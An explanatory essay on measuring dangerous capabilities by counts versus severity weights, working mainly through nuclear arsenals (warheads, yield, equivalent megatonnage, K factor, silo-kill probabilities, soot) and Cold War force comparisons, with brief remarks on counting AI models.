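# Counting Dangerous Capabilities or Weighting Them by Severity

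## What do counts and severity-weighted measures measure?

Governments, researchers and journalists often describe dangerous capabilities by counting them. They report how many nuclear warheads a state owns, how many states own any, or how many artificial intelligence (AI) models companies released in a year. In a count, every item adds one, whatever harm it could do. A severity-weighted measure weights each item by the harm it could do or has done, then adds up the results. The two measures can differ on which of two dangers is larger and on whether a danger is growing.

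For example, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026), which compares states' conduct with the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, puts Israel at 90 warheads and North Korea at 60. It also estimates each arsenal's yield, the energy its weapons would release, measured as an equivalent weight of TNT. Israel's yield is 2.5 megatons (million tons) and North Korea's is 3. By these figures, North Korea has a third fewer warheads than Israel but a fifth more explosive energy.

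The example depends on estimates by analysts at the Federation of American Scientists, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) explain in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* how uncertain some of them are. Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, but the estimate of 90 is based on its delivery platforms and on US intelligence estimates. North Korea may have enough material for at least 90 warheads and has perhaps assembled 60. The Monitor's figures imply that those 60 average 50 kilotons (thousand tons) each. If the average were below about 42 kilotons, Israel would lead on total yield too.

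### Three kinds of measure

The simplest measure is a possession indicator, a yes-or-no variable for whether an actor has a capability at all. For nuclear weapons, it equals one for nine states and zero for every other actor, so Russia and North Korea score the same. Under the Monitor's similar reading of the prohibition treaty, a single weapon is enough to make a stockpile. The indicator also stays at zero until a state has a weapon, however close it is to building one. Iran's score did not change as its stock of uranium enriched to 60% purity grew by more than 250 kilograms in a year, to about 441 kilograms in June 2025.

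A count needs a unit (what adds one) and a boundary (which items are in). A severity-weighted measure needs both of those and a weight for every item. If an actor has N items, and item i has severity sᵢ, then:

- possession indicator = 1 if N ≥ 1, otherwise 0
- count = N
- severity-weighted total: S = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N

Researchers can apply a count and a weighted sum to the same items. Our World in Data's *Estimated number of nuclear warheads deliverable in first strike* (2025) counts the long-range warheads that states could deliver in one strike. Its companion series, *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2025), measures the same warheads in equivalent megatons, a unit that adjusts yield to reflect the area a weapon can destroy. The severity weight used here is plain yield, which is cruder but easier to follow. The mean yields in the table are the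 Monitor's yield estimates divided by its warhead numbers.

| State | Warheads available for use, early 2026 | Estimated total yield (megatons) | Mean yield per warhead (kilotons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 4,400 | 970.8 | 221 |
| United States | 3,700 | 678.7 | 183 |
| China | 620 | 305.8 | 493 |
| France | 290 | 41 | 141 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 22.5 | 100 |
| India | 190 | 5.3 | 28 |
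| Pakistan | 170 | 3.4 | 20 |
| Israel | 90 | 2.5 | 28 |
| North Korea | 60 | 3 | 50 |

Only Israel and North Korea change places when the nine states are ranked by yield instead of warhead count, so counting works almost as well for putting them in order. The proportions differ more. The United States has six times as many usable warheads as China but only 2.2 times the yield, and China has 6% of the world's usable warheads but 15% of the megatons.

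### Weapons and AI models as things to count

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes. A delivery vehicle is the missile or bomber that carries it. Some missiles have a MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) payload, which is a set of several warheads that the attacker can aim at separate targets.

When some missiles carry several independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), the choice of unit can change which force ranks as larger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 40 SS-18 missiles with ten warheads each and 50 silo-based Topol-M missiles with one warhead each. The Topol-M force has more missiles, but the SS-18 force has more warheads, 400 to 50. The SS-18 force also has more total yield, 200 to 320 megatons against 40. Its lead by yield is between five and eight to one, compared with eight to one by warheads,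 because each Topol-M warhead (800 kilotons) is at least as big as each SS-18 warhead (500 to 800 kilotons). The choice of unit also affects how countries rank. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) reports that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but a far smaller stock of warheads.

Warheads differ from one another at least as much as missiles do. The US Army once had a bazooka-type weapon, the Davy Crockett, whose warhead yielded 20 tons (Norris, 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). One Topol-M warhead has 40,000 times that yield, but each adds one to a count of warheads.

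Analysts also sort warheads by status. Deployed warheads are on delivery vehicles or at bases that have them. Stockpiled warheads are all those in military custody and earmarked for use, whether deployed or in storage. A state's total inventory also includes retired warheads, which await dismantlement. Whether a count rises or falls can depend on which of these categories it includes. During 2025 the world's total inventory fell by about 144 warheads, to 12,187, while the number available for use rose by 141, to 9,745. The total fell because Russia and the United States dismantled some retired warheads.

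Counts in AI usually cover models or benchmarks. An AI model is a trained program, and its developer releases it by letting other people use it. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems going back to 1950. A system qualifies if it is reliably documented, includes a learning component and was actually trained, regardless of whether it could cause harm. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released, and "large-scale" if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The large-scale threshold is fixed, unlike the frontier threshold, which rises as models grow, so growth in the number of large-scale models partly reflects growth in the computing power that developers can afford.

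A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Epoch AI tracks results on more than 40 benchmarks and also combines benchmark results into a single score, called a composite index.

### Capability, intent, exposure and harm

The word "danger" covers at least four things that someone might measure. Capability is what an actor or a system could do. Intent is what an actor means to do. Exposure is who and what the harm could reach. Realised harm is the damage that has already happened.

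A country can be capable of building a nuclear weapon without intending to build one. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in November 2025 that building a nuclear weapon was not on the agenda. A month later, the spokesperson for Iran's atomic energy organisation said that building one would be straightforward if Iran decided to. Both statements could be true, since the first concerns intent and the second capability.

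The harm a bomb does depends on exposure, meaning where it goes off and who is there, as well as on its yield. In 1962 the United States set off the 104-kiloton Sedan device 194 metres beneath the Nevada Test Site, leaving a crater 390 metres across. The Hiroshima bomb had about a seventh of that yield, but it killed 140,000 people, according to Euronews (2026).

This is also why converting yield into deaths gives wrong results. The Monitor puts the yield of the world's usable warheads at more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs. Multiplying that by Hiroshima's 140,000 deaths gives about 19 billion people, more than twice the number alive. The calculation treats "Hiroshima equivalents", a unit of capability, as if each one would cause the harm that occurred in one particular city.

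All the measures of arsenals described so far concern capability. A possession indicator shows whether the capability exists, a warhead count shows how many warheads there are, and total yield shows how much energy they could release. None of them measures intent or exposure. The number of deployed warheads comes closest to measuring something beyond capability because it reflects readiness, and the Monitor warns that its rise makes rapid escalation, miscalculation and accidental use more likely. Logs of AI incidents record realised harm and sometimes near misses, so a rising number of incidents and a rising number of capable models are evidence about different things.

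### Count times mean severity

A single piece of arithmetic connects the count with the severity-weighted total. Let w be the mean severity, the total S divided by the count N. Then

S = N × w

and for any two arsenals, or for one arsenal at two dates, labelled A and B,

S_A / S_B = (N_A / N_B) × (w_A / w_B).

For North Korea against Israel, the count ratio is 60/90, or 0.67, and the ratio of mean yields is 50/27.8, or 1.8. Their product is 1.2, so North Korea leads by a fifth in total yield. The identity holds for any weights because it follows from the definition of a mean, so it cannot show that yield (or any other weight) is a good stand-in for harm. It does show that a count leaves out exactly the ratio of mean weights, w_A / w_B.

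The severity-weighted total is the count multiplied by mean severity, so the count and the total change in the same proportion only if mean severity stays the same. Suppose an arsenal has 100 weapons of severity 10, a total of 1,000. Some years later it has 80 weapons with a mean severity of 15, a total of 1,200. The count has fallen by 20%, but mean severity has risen by 50%, so the total has risen by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). If mean severity had risen by 25%, the total would have stayed the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). With a smaller rise, the total would have fallen, but by a smaller percentage than the count.

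Scrapping the 20 mildest weapons would raise the mean severity of the remainder, but it cannot raise the total. The total can rise while the count falls only if the owner adds more severe weapons or upgrades the ones it keeps.

The early US arsenal provides examples of all these cases. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists the number of weapons and their total megatonnage for each year up to 1961. From 1945 to 1947, the stockpile grew from 2 weapons to 13, and its yield from 0.04 megatons to 0.26. The mean yield was 20 kilotons in each of those years, so both totals grew 6.5-fold and a count measured the arsenal's growth as well as total yield did.

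Between 1953 and 1955, as hydrogen bombs entered the stockpile, the number of weapons roughly doubled, from 1,169 to 2,422, while total yield rose about fortyfold, from 73 megatons to 2,880. The count therefore reflected little of the increase in yield. From 1960 to 1961 it erred in the other direction. The number of weapons rose by 19%, from 18,638 to 22,229, but total yield fell by 47%, from 20,491 megatons to 10,948, because the mean yield per weapon dropped from 1.1 megatons to 0.49. The number of warheads kept rising until it peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the NNSA, the US agency responsible for the stockpile. By then total yield was 38% below its 1960 level.

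The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) describes a later fall in the average yield of US weapons, from a peak above one megaton to just above 200 kilotons. A count of weapons tracks total yield only when average yield stays steady, and for most of the nuclear age it has not done so in the United States.

### A wrong number and a wrong measure

A count can mislead in two ways. The analyst may have miscounted something that was sensible to count (a wrong number), or accurately counted something that does not answer the question (a wrong measure). One way to tell these apart is to ask whether perfect information would fix the problem, since it would correct only a wrong number.

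Counts of nuclear weapons are often wrong because states keep the numbers secret. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda think it was closer to 4,400. A count can also change because analysts revise their estimates. Kristensen and Korda's estimate of the world's deployed warheads rose by about 100 over 2025, and one main reason was that they had reassessed Russian deployments. A reader could easily mistake that part of the increase for a build-up.

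The US figures for 1960 and 1961 illustrate how the right measure depends on the question. They are the government's own records, so miscounting is unlikely to explain much. The 19% rise in weapons was the wrong measure of how much explosive energy the stockpile held, however carefully officials had counted. But the count was the right measure, and megatonnage the wrong one, for finding how many weapons the military had to guard.

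Legal definitions can produce the same error. New START, the US-Russian treaty that limited long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, counted the warheads actually on missiles but only one for each heavy bomber, however many the bomber could carry. Russia declared 1,549 deployed strategic warheads in September 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. Kristensen and colleagues put the figure for early 2026 at 1,796. They explain that their figure is higher than the treaty data because they also include weapons stored at bomber bases, a difference that better inspection would not have removed.

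A severity-weighted measure can still mislead if the weight is poorly chosen. In 1957 the United States had 5,543 weapons with a total yield of 17,546 megatons. It now has about 3,700 usable warheads with a total yield of 679 megatons. Judged by either the count or the total yield, today's arsenal looks much less dangerous. But Kristensen and colleagues reject comparisons between today's warhead numbers and those of the 1950s because they consider today's forces "vastly more capable". If they are right, yield leaves out something important about what a weapon can do, quite possibly its accuracy.

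Epoch AI describes its list of AI models as non-exhaustive, so a count taken from it will miss some models. More thorough searching would reduce that error, but even a complete count would give a small research model the same weight as the most capable system of its year.

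## How is a warhead's destructive power turned into a number?

Total yield is one way to weight warheads by the harm they could do, but it is a poor one for many purposes. Cold War analysts built several alternatives, which the CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance Evolution and Measurement 1965-1976* (1976) sorts by complexity. Static measures add up some characteristic of the weapons, such as their yield. Quasi-dynamic measures weight each weapon by its ability to destroy a standard target but don't account for where the enemy's real targets are. Dynamic measures estimate the result of a particular attack. By 1976, the Soviet Union led on some measures and the United States on others, so no single figure could settle the comparison.

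Suppose an attacker can have either one 9-megaton warhead or ten 40-kiloton warheads. If the attacker fired many of the large warheads at one target, half would land within 0.7 nautical miles (1.3 kilometres) of it. For the small warheads, the distance is 0.3 nautical miles (560 metres). This distance is called the circular error probable, or CEP, and a smaller one means a more accurate weapon. These figures are illustrative and do not describe real missiles. The small warheads lead 10 to 1 by count, but the large one leads 22.5 to 1 by gross yield (9 megatons against a total of 0.4).

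### From yield to area

Gross yield exaggerates what large warheads can do to a city, because a blast wave spreads in three dimensions and a city is more or less flat. Santa Fe Corporation's *Measures and Trends U.S. and U.S.S.R. Strategic Force Effectiveness* (1978), a study for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, derives the correction as follows:

- The volume of air in which the blast exceeds a given pressure is proportional to the yield, Y.
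- That volume is also proportional to the cube of the blast radius, r, so r is proportional to Y^(1/3).
- The area on the ground is πr², so it is proportional to Y^(2/3).

Eight times the yield therefore gives twice the radius and four times the area. Equivalent megatonnage (EMT) applies this correction to each warhead and adds up the results:

EMT = Y₁^(2/3) + Y₂^(2/3) + … + Y_N^(2/3), with each Y in megatons.

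A one-megaton warhead scores exactly 1. Each 40-kiloton warhead scores 0.117, nearly three times its yield in megatons, so the ten together score 1.17. The 9-megaton warhead scores 4.33, which is 3.7 times their combined score, though its yield is 22.5 times their combined yield.

Under the same formula, dividing a fixed yield equally among n warheads multiplies EMT by n^(1/3), so an attacker can cover 2.15 times as much area with ten warheads as with one of the same total yield. The number of warheads therefore gives some information about destructive power that total yield does not.

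This affects the comparison of Israel with North Korea. By the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's estimates, North Korea's 60 warheads have a fifth more total yield than Israel's 90. If every warhead had the mean yield of its arsenal, Israel would have 8.3 equivalent megatons and North Korea 8.1, which is a tie given how uncertain the yields are.

The CIA raised a weapon's yield to the two-thirds power below one megaton, but to the one-half power above it. The smaller exponent was a rough allowance for the layout of cities, not for a difference in blast. Buildings and factories are spread unevenly over an urban area, so much of a very large explosion falls on ground with little to destroy.

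A 20-megaton weapon equals 7.4 one-megaton weapons under the two-thirds power and 4.5 under the one-half power. Santa Fe Corporation used both powers. It wrote in its summary that a 20-megaton weapon destroys a little more than seven times as much as a one-megaton weapon, but it applied the square root above one megaton in its EMT calculations. In the worked example, the CIA's rule cuts the large warhead's score from 4.3 to 3.0 and reduces its lead to 2.6 to 1.

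The two-thirds power follows from geometry, but the square root is a judgement about targets. The CIA acknowledged that it had derived its version of EMT from the best way to target American cities, and Soviet cities would have given a different value. The CIA also warned that EMT is a bad guide to weapons of 100 kilotons or less, because at those yields other effects determine the area of destruction more than blast pressure does. All ten small warheads in the example fall in that range, so their score of 1.17 is probably the least reliable figure in the comparison.

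### Lethal area and throw-weight

Lethal area, unlike EMT, has a physical unit. It is the number of square nautical miles that would be exposed to at least a chosen overpressure (pressure above that of the surrounding air) if every warhead in the force exploded. The CIA chose 15 pounds per square inch (psi), enough to destroy reinforced buildings and most industrial plants. Lethal area is proportional to yield raised to the two-thirds power at every yield, so the ratio in favor of the 9-megaton warhead is again 3.7 to 1.

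Adding up lethal areas assumes that none overlap. If the attacker aimed all ten small warheads at one port, much of the blast would hit ground that another warhead had already flattened, and the true area would be smaller than the sum. The total also includes weapons reserved for missile silos, where the area of a 15-psi blast is irrelevant.

Throw-weight, a measure of the missile rather than the explosion, is the weight of everything the missile carries towards its target, including warheads, decoys and the final stage that releases them. The two payloads in the example would tie if the same type of missile could carry either. Leitenberg (1985) writes in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that decoys and the machinery for releasing several warheads can take up a third to a half of throw-weight.

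Throw-weight is mainly useful for estimating what a force could become, since a missile with spare lifting capacity can carry more warheads once engineers make them lighter. Some Western observers worried about this in the 1970s because Soviet missiles could lift more than American ones. Others replied that beyond a certain level, extra throw-weight served no purpose. The measure has no natural equivalent for bombers, so analysts had to leave them out or add the weight of their bombs, which is a different quantity.

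### Accuracy and the K factor

None of these measures includes accuracy. That is a tolerable omission for an attack on a large city, but a missile silo is a small, reinforced target, and a warhead has to land close to it. The K factor, also called lethality or counter-military potential, combines yield with accuracy:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Y is again in megatons, and CEP is in nautical miles. Halving the CEP multiplies K by four, the same gain as an eightfold increase in yield. (Leitenberg writes that halving the CEP raises K eightfold, but the formula in the same study gives four.)

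The 9-megaton warhead has a K of 4.33/0.49, or 8.8. Each small warhead has a K of 0.117/0.09, or 1.3, so the ten together have 13.0. The ten have a higher total K, although their combined yield is less than a twentieth of the large warhead's.

The CIA did not use K in this form. It made two adjustments to avoid giving too much weight to small or very accurate weapons:

- For yields below 0.2 megatons, it raised yield to the power 0.8 instead of two-thirds.
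- It allowed no weapon a K above 148.

The first adjustment reverses the result, although the physics of the explosions is the same in both calculations. Each 40-kiloton warhead now scores 0.85, so the ten together score 8.5, slightly less than the single warhead's unchanged 8.8. The rule also creates an odd jump at 0.2 megatons, where a warhead just below the threshold scores about a fifth less than an equally accurate one just above it.

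The cap is easier to defend. As CEP approaches zero, K approaches infinity, but a warhead cannot destroy a silo more than once. A one-megaton weapon reaches the cap of 148 at a CEP of about 150 metres. By Leitenberg's figures, a K of 143 already gives a 99% chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 1,000 psi, so the cap takes effect at about the point where more accuracy would stop helping against such a silo. The cap does not affect the example, because no warhead in it comes near 148.

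### The chance of destroying one target

K says nothing about how strong the target is. To get from K to a probability, Santa Fe Corporation made two assumptions. One is that aiming errors follow a circular normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) centred on the target. The other is that the warhead destroys the target if it lands within some lethal radius, R, and otherwise does no damage. The single-shot kill probability is then

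P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

If R equals the CEP, P is one half, as the definition of CEP requires. R grows with the cube root of yield and shrinks as the target gets harder. For a target that can withstand h psi, one approximation in the study is R = Y^(1/3) × (16/h)^(1/3) nautical miles. Substituting this gives

P = 1 − 0.5^(K × (16/h)^(2/3)),

so K contains everything the formula needs to know about the weapon, and h everything it needs to know about the target.

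Against a 1,000-psi silo, the 9-megaton warhead has a lethal radius of 0.52 nautical miles, which is less than its CEP, and a 32% chance of destroying the silo. A 40-kiloton warhead has to land within 0.086 nautical miles (160 metres) and has a 5.6% chance. If the attacker aims all ten small warheads at the same silo, the chance that at least one destroys it is 44%. If the attacker aims each at a different silo, they destroy 0.56 silos on average, compared with 0.32 for the large warhead.

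These percentages depend on the approximation for R. By Leitenberg's figures, an even chance of destroying a 1,000-psi silo requires a K of 21, but by the formula above it requires about 16. If the requirement is 21, the chance of destroying a single silo falls to 25% for the large warhead and 35% for the ten small ones. The ten small warheads still have the better chance because the silo's assumed strength enters both calculations through the same term.

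A measure with a cut-off is more fragile. The CIA's counterforce index, which estimates how many hard targets a force could destroy, counts a weapon only if one or two of that type would have at least a 50% chance of destroying the target. A weapon therefore needs a single-shot probability of at least 29.3%. The small warheads score zero. The large one counts if its probability is 32% but not if it is 25%, so a modest change in an uncertain input can determine whether it counts at all.

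For softer targets, the number of warheads matters more. If ten radar stations, each able to withstand 16 psi, stood far apart, the large warhead would almost certainly destroy the one it was aimed at but leave the other nine standing. The ten small warheads, each with a 59% chance of destroying its target, would destroy about six. If the stations stood close together, however, all ten could fall within the large warhead's two-mile lethal radius. Leitenberg generalizes from such differences that EMT suits soft targets spread over a wide area, the number of warheads suits soft targets at a single point, and kill probability suits hard targets.

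| Measure | One 9-megaton warhead | Ten 40-kiloton warheads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count | 1 | 10 |
| Gross yield (megatons) | 9 | 0.4 |
| EMT, CIA rule | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Lethal area (one-megaton weapon = 1) | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Throw-weight | Same, if one missile type can carry either | Same |
| K factor, unadjusted | 8.8 | 13.0 |
| K factor, CIA adjustments | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Chance of destroying one 1,000-psi silo | 32% | 44% |
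| Expected number of separated 16-psi targets destroyed | 1.0 | 5.9 |

### Simulating an exchange

All the figures in the table assume that every warhead survives until launch and then works. Exchange models, the main kind of dynamic measure, drop at least part of that assumption. Santa Fe Corporation simulated a first strike by each superpower on the other's land-based missiles. For each year, it calculated the chance that an attacking warhead would destroy a silo, assigned two warheads to each silo where the attacker had enough, and assumed that 85% of the warheads would work. It then added up the launchers and warheads that the victim would have left.

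A simplified version of such a model shows how silo hardness affects the outcome of an attack. Leitenberg gives the Mk12A, a warhead for the US Minuteman missile, a 76.6% chance of destroying a 1,000-psi silo and a 59% chance against a 2,000-psi silo. Suppose the attacker sends two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and each warhead has an independent 85% chance of working. A 1,000-psi silo survives with probability (1 − 0.85 × 0.766)², or 12%, so about 120 silos remain. If the silos can withstand 2,000 psi, about 250 remain. The victim then has about twice as many missiles left to retaliate with, even though the attacker's warhead count, EMT and K factor are the same.

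An exchange model can also show a weakness of concentrating warheads. If the ten small warheads in the example were on one missile, an enemy could destroy all ten by destroying its silo. A static total would be ten warheads whether or not they shared a missile.

But this realism requires assumptions, and some of Santa Fe Corporation's were strong. It left bombers and submarines out of the exchange, assumed that the victim would not launch its missiles while the attack was on its way, and ignored fratricide, in which one explosion destroys or deflects another warhead arriving nearby. The result also depends on the attacker's goal. The model maximised the number of launchers destroyed, but an attacker who wanted to destroy as many warheads as possible would have chosen different silos.

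Leitenberg surveyed more than 40 exchange models and related estimates. He concluded that most published figures for US losses in a Soviet strike were far too high because they ignored such uncertainties. The CIA considered dynamic measures of little use for predicting how a war would end. They are better suited to comparing two forces under the same stated assumptions, where some of the errors affect both sides.

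### Fallout and unintended damage

The measures so far count damage from blast, and mostly damage that the attacker intends. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which examines a conflict in the early to mid-1980s, shows what they miss. Soviet missile warheads had much higher yields than American ones. This made little difference to how well each side could deliberately destroy civilian targets, but it meant that Soviet attacks on military or economic targets would do far more damage to the people nearby. In an attack on silos, the extra yield partly substitutes for accuracy, but it also increases the danger to people living near them.

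Radioactive fallout depends heavily on the height of the explosion. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, the heights that maximise the area of blast damage also tend to minimise fallout. An explosion at the surface damages a smaller area but produces more fallout, because the fireball sweeps up soil and debris. In the review's scenario for a large war, 1,080 of the 2,000 warheads explode at or near the surface. A warhead has the same EMT at any height, so a ranking by EMT does not account for how much fallout contaminates the land downwind.

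Congress did not ask the committee to assess fallout, so even this review covers only part of the harm. In a chapter first published by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Frankel argues that past assessments have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of nuclear war, and that nobody can yet produce an assessment that covers every effect.

### Soot as a rival measure

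Fire may be the most serious omission. Nuclear explosions over cities could start fires large enough to send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight, cool the planet and damage harvests in countries that had no part in the war. If that happened, the amount of soot would be a better measure of severity than the size of the blast.

The National Academies adapt a formula that researchers developed for burning vegetation. In words, the amount of soot is

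area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram of fuel burned.

Yield mainly affects the first factor, while the second depends on what is on the ground. One set of estimates for US urban land, averaged over buildings and open space, gives 13 kilograms of fuel per square metre in residential areas, 24 in commercial areas and 44 in industrial ones. Two fires covering the same area could therefore differ more than threefold in fuel. The last two factors are also uncertain, because researchers know little about how a city burns after a blast has turned part of it to rubble.

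The committee's scenarios show how much total yield can differ from yield over cities. The table adds up the warheads and rounded yields in three of them.

| Scenario | Warheads | Total yield (megatons) | Warheads in or next to urban areas | Yield in or next to urban areas (megatons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large exchange | 2,000 | 815 | 400 | 88 |
| Moderate exchange | 400 | 154 | 180 | 84 |
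| Regional exchange | 150 | 3 | 20 | 0.4 |

The large exchange has five times as many warheads as the moderate one and 5.3 times the total yield, but only 5% more yield in or near cities. If urban fires produce most of the soot, both the warhead count and total megatonnage greatly exaggerate the difference in soot between the two wars. Using yield alone is a problem because a different choice of targets would change the comparison. The committee offers the scenarios as plausible inputs for future studies, but assigns them no probabilities and does not estimate how much soot each would produce.

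Soot's effect also depends on how high it rises. Rain and other processes clear smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but smoke in the stratosphere can stay for years. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) explains that an intense enough fire can drive smoke upwards with its own heat. Citing earlier research, it adds that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on Indian and Pakistani cities could endanger food production worldwide. Those bombs would have a total yield of about 1.5 megatons, slightly less than two of the 800-kiloton warheads on Russia's Topol-M missiles. Their EMT would be about 6.1, against 1.7 for the two warheads, but EMT, like yield, would be the same if all the bombs fell on desert.

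Recent studies still use soot scenarios of this kind. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) assumes 5 million tonnes of soot for a war between India and Pakistan and 150 million for one between the United States and Russia. It studies only the change in ultraviolet light at ground level, and finds that this change would cause thousands of additional deaths even after the smaller war.

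Scientists disagree about whether so much soot would reach the stratosphere, though they largely accept that a great deal of soot at high altitude would cool the climate. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes a split since the 1980s between scientists at universities and civilian agencies, who generally expect severe cooling, and scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories, who generally do not. Ross suggests that the laboratories' interest in a strong nuclear posture has influenced their judgement. That may be true, but it doesn't show how high smoke rises from a burning city. The National Academies found the uncertainties too great to say how severe the effects of a given war would be, and those about fires and their emissions are among the largest.

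So soot cannot yet replace yield as a precise weight for each warhead. Better data on cities and fires might fix part of this, but adding up the weights may still be inaccurate. The National Academies note that once smoke is thick enough, more of it may block little additional sunlight. The hundredth burning city would then add less darkness than the first, so the climatic harm from one warhead would depend on how many others had already exploded, which a simple sum of fixed weights cannot represent.

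## How did the choice of measure change estimates of the nuclear threat?

In the mid-1960s the United States led the Soviet Union on every simple measure of long-range nuclear forces, so analysts who preferred different measures could agree on who was ahead. By November 1976, when the CIA compared the two forces, which country was ahead depended on the measure used.

| Measure | Leader in 1976 | How the balance had moved |
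| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery vehicles (missile launchers and bombers) | Soviet Union | Soviet lead in land-based missiles from 1970 and in submarine launchers from 1974–75 |
| Equivalent megatonnage (EMT) | Soviet Union | Soviet lead since the early 1970s |
| Missile throw-weight | Soviet Union | Wide Soviet lead since the late 1960s |
| Missile throw-weight plus bomber payload | Neither | Rough balance since the early 1970s |
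| Lethal area at 15 psi | Soviet Union | Soviet lead since 1970 |
| Missile warheads | United States | US MIRVs outweighed the growth in Soviet launchers |
| Missile warheads plus bomber weapons | United States | US lead widened in the early 1970s |
| Missile K factor | United States | US lead grew in the early 1970s |
| Counterforce index, 1,000-psi targets | United States | Large US lead |

The measures disagreed because the two countries built different kinds of missiles. The Soviet Union relied on large, less accurate ones, while the United States chose smaller, more accurate ones and began fitting them with MIRVs in 1970, about five years before the Soviet Union did. Measures that gave more weight to size therefore favoured the Soviet Union, and those that gave more weight to accuracy or separate warheads favoured the United States. Counts could favour either country, because the Soviet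 Union had more delivery vehicles and the United States had more warheads.

The Soviet lead in throw-weight also depended on leaving out bombers, of which the United States had many more. To include them, the CIA added the weight of each bomber's typical load. By this measure, a late-model B-52 with ten weapons (four bombs and six short-range missiles) scored 10,272 kilograms, less than the 11,364 for a Soviet Bear with one very heavy missile. The American bomber force was still large enough to produce a rough balance. There was a case for keeping bombers separate, because they were worse than missiles at attacking silos and a single hit could destroy every weapon on board.

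Readiness also affected the estimates. The CIA included submarines in overhaul in its count of delivery vehicles but not in its other measures. The United States kept about half of its missile submarines at sea, while the Soviet Union normally kept no more than 15% on patrol. If the two countries had owned equal numbers of submarine launchers, the United States would have had at least three times as many at sea.

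Some of these leads mattered little for deterrence. In 1965 Robert McNamara, then US defense secretary, suggested that being able to destroy a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet industry should be enough to deter an attack. By 1976 each side could in theory expose more than 29,000 square nautical miles (about 100,000 square kilometres) of the other's territory to a blast pressure of 15 psi. If that was enough to meet McNamara's standard, a Soviet lead in lethal area added little to the threat against American cities.

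### Thirteen measures and a forecast

Two years later, Santa Fe Corporation compared the superpowers on thirteen measures for the Defense Nuclear Agency, and projected the trends to 1986. The measures fell into three groups:

- **Forces:** delivery vehicles, independently targetable warheads, and defensive systems such as interceptor aircraft.
- **Weapons:** throw-weight of land-based missiles, maximum range of submarine missiles, gross yield, EMT, lethal area and accuracy.
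- **Ability to attack:** hard-target kill capability, K factor, land-based launchers surviving a first strike, and "retaliatory equivalent weapons", which estimates what the surviving weapons could do to a standard set of targets.

The study projected that by 1986 the Soviet Union would lead clearly in delivery vehicles and defensive systems, and the United States would lead in warheads. It rated the Soviet Union ahead on four of the six weapons measures and the United States ahead on one, accuracy. The two were nearly tied on the sixth, submarine missile range, because the new American Trident missile would reach about 4,000 nautical miles and its Soviet counterpart 4,200.

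The four measures out of six that favored the Soviet Union were throw-weight, gross yield, EMT and lethal area, and all four largely reflected the size of its land-based missiles. Gross yield, EMT and lethal area are calculated from the yields of the same warheads, and throw-weight limits how much yield a missile can carry. Santa Fe Corporation itself traced the projected Soviet leads in EMT and lethal area mainly to land-based missiles.

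The projected Soviet advantages were 3.8 to 1 in land-based throw-weight and 2.1 to 1 in equivalent megatonnage. The study warned against reading such ratios without the underlying numbers. It argued that a lead of 1,300 delivery vehicles to 1,000 would mean little, but that the same ratio might matter if one side could destroy 13,000 targets and the other 10,000.

The forecasts also assumed a new arms agreement between the two governments and depended on which aircraft counted as strategic. American officials wanted to include the Soviet Backfire bomber, but Soviet officials said it was a medium bomber for missions closer to home.

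### How the balance may have looked from Moscow

Soviet planners may have used different measures altogether. Levy (1992), in *Soviet Strategic Nuclear Measures of Effectiveness*, searched Soviet military writing for measures that the General Staff might have used and identified four. Each is a ratio of Soviet to American forces:

- The quantitative ratio compares numbers of warheads.
- The equivalent-TNT ratio compares EMT, with the two-thirds power for warheads of every size.
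- The Anureyev ratio, which General I. I. Anureyev proposed in 1967, reduces each side's equivalent TNT to allow for weapons that the enemy would destroy on the ground or shoot down.
- The destruction-potential ratio compares how many targets each side could expect to destroy, given how hard those targets are.

Levy applied the first three measures to Western data on the forces of 1962 to 1988. The Soviet Union reached near-parity in number of warheads only in 1984, with 10,005 against 10,489. In equivalent TNT, it drew level twelve years earlier, in 1972, and led by 1.8 to 1 by 1984.

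The Anureyev ratio was even less stable. Levy calculated it for two illustrative wars. If the Soviet Union struck first, 80% of its weapons and 40% of American ones would survive on the ground. If the United States struck first, the percentages were reversed. The choice of war changes the ratio fourfold in any given year, because one side's survival rate doubles while the other's halves. The ratio reached parity in 1966 assuming a Soviet first strike and in 1984 assuming an American one. The assumption about who attacked therefore affected the result about as much as 18 years of Soviet build-up.

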